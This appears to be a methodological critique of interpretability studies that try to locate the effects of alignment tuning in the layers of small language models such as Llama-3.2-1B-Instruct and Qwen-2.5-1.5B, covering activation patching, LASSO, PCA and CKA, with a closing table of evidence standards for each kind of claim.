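The study is also unclear about which kind of training it examines. A figure caption labels the tuned model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, as DPO, but the text describes it as the product of supervised fine-tuning. Meta used both, so the comparison can't isolate preference training.

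### Why do the late layers show so little effect?

Patching the whole hidden state after the last block should give nearly the full effect, no matter where training changed the model, but Chaudhury found little effect from patching at that point.

One possible explanation is that the two models have similar average margins. The score would then contain little alignment effect to locate, and a large effect in the middle would be an overshoot caused by combining mismatched parts. Another is that the patch replaced only part of the state, perhaps at only some token positions. Its effect could then fade with depth regardless of where training had acted, as happens when researchers patch only the prompt. The two models' unpatched margins would help distinguish these explanations, but Chaudhury doesn't report them.

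The noise control makes a partial patch more plausible. Replacing the state at every position with noise should ruin the model's predictions and greatly change the margins of individual answer pairs, though these changes could average out.

Chaudhury interprets the reverse patch's weak effect as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction. But if the middle patches replaced whole states, the results would suggest redundancy rather than a single bottleneck, because tuned early blocks could raise the margin with base late blocks, and tuned late blocks could maintain it with base early ones.

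### The negative coefficient and the four components

Layer 8's coefficient in the regression is −0.18. Chaudhury standardised the distances, so the predicted gain was 0.18 lower when the two models' layer-8 states were one standard deviation further apart than average. If the change at layer 8 produced the gain, we would expect a larger change to bring a larger gain. The negative sign is therefore hardly evidence that layer 8 plays a role, though it doesn't rule one out, because a distance ignores the direction of a change.

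The zero coefficients for the other layers are also weak evidence. Distances at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated because changes accumulate, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest. With 80 answer pairs, LASSO could well select a different layer in a new sample.

According to the text, the four components contain about 15 percent of the variance in the tuned states, but a table for layer 9 gives a variance ratio of 0.986. These can't be the same quantity. The higher figure might be a share of squared length without centering, since the formula for the decomposition has no centering step. A few very large coordinates can dominate such a share. The paper doesn't explain the lower figure.

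Neither figure shows that alignment is low-rank, because Chaudhury decomposed the tuned model's states, not their difference from the base model's states. The four components may describe variation that both models share. A better test would patch in the leading components of the difference and compare them with the same number of random directions.

The same table gives an average of 160.3 for the full patch and 161.6 for the four components. If these are changes in the margin in nats, the full patch multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 10⁶⁹, which is hard to interpret as a change in preference. Differences in answer length may explain part of the increase. The score sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so if a patch lowers each token's log-probability by 2 nats and the rejected answer is 80 tokens longer, the margin rises by 160 with no change in preference.

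In another experiment, Chaudhury patched in states that the tuned model produced while processing either the preferred or the rejected answer. States from the preferred answer raised the margin, and those from the rejected answer lowered it. But such states contain information about the answer's words, so even the base model's states could make those words more likely. Repeating the experiment with the base model's states would test this. The preferred answer's states had a positive effect across layers, which doesn't fit well with a single bottleneck in the middle.

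In this pair of models and on these 80 answer pairs, replacing middle-layer states with the tuned model's changed the score more than replacing early or late ones. This result doesn't show that training changed the middle layers most, or that those layers' own weights produce the effect.

Some of the missing evidence would take little work to obtain. If the patches did replace whole states, the two patching directions and the two unpatched margins provide all four combinations in Zhou's test. Chaudhury could then calculate how much the late blocks depend on earlier changes at every depth. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length would also show how much of the effect remains.

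### Nominating layers with CKA and testing them with patches

Measuring CKA at every layer takes little compute, while patching takes more runs, so it makes sense to choose candidate layers with CKA and test them with patching. Usama and Chang did this in their study of models with and without a system prompt, and the design would also suit comparing a base model with its tuned version.

They counted a layer as affected if its CKA fell below 0.95. As a null, they compared states under identical prompts and got a CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. By these figures, the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the null value, not about 300 as they report. That gap is still large enough for a CKA below 0.95 to suggest a real change.

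A CKA value above 0.95 is harder to interpret because Usama and Chang's study has no baseline for unrelated states. They computed CKA over the tokens of one query at a time, and a short query has far fewer tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so even quite different states could score highly. This weakens their conclusion that safety instructions barely alter a model's computation. They based that conclusion on finding that safety instructions affected 7 percent of layers on average, compared with 50 percent for persona instructions.

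The patching test doesn't settle that question either, because its ten coding requests couldn't show which layers matter for refusing harmful requests. It also didn't compare the five layers with the lowest CKA to a random set or to layers at similar depths. On average, only about one of Qwen-2.5-1.5B's 28 layers had a CKA below 0.95, so by the study's own criterion, most of the five "affected" layers in that model were unaffected.

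A stronger version would use CKA to choose layers on half of the inputs, then patch those layers on the other half and measure the behaviour in the claim. It would also patch random layers from the same part of the network. If the chosen layers did no better than the random ones, the difference CKA measured between the states would not be a useful guide to the behaviour.

### What would support or refute each kind of claim?

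| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training changed these weights most | A verified parent checkpoint and the relative norm of every matrix's change | Other matrices changed more by the same measure |
| The models' states differ most at this depth | A similarity index with both nulls, plus the distance between average states, on inputs where the behaviour differs | The peak disappears after bias correction or moves with a new sample |
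| This block computes something new | Outputs of both versions of the block on the same states | The outputs match on both models' states |
| These activations carry the behaviour | Joint patches in both directions, compared with random sets | Random sets of the same size recover as much |
| Changes to these weights help produce the behaviour | Weight exchanges in both directions, with control sets matched for size and norm | Neither exchange affects the behaviour more than the control sets do, even jointly with other components |
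| The late blocks' changes work without earlier ones | Late blocks of both models, run on both models' states | The late blocks' gain vanishes on base states |
| The behaviour sits only here | Joint exchanges of the chosen set and of everything outside it | Another set also transfers the behaviour |
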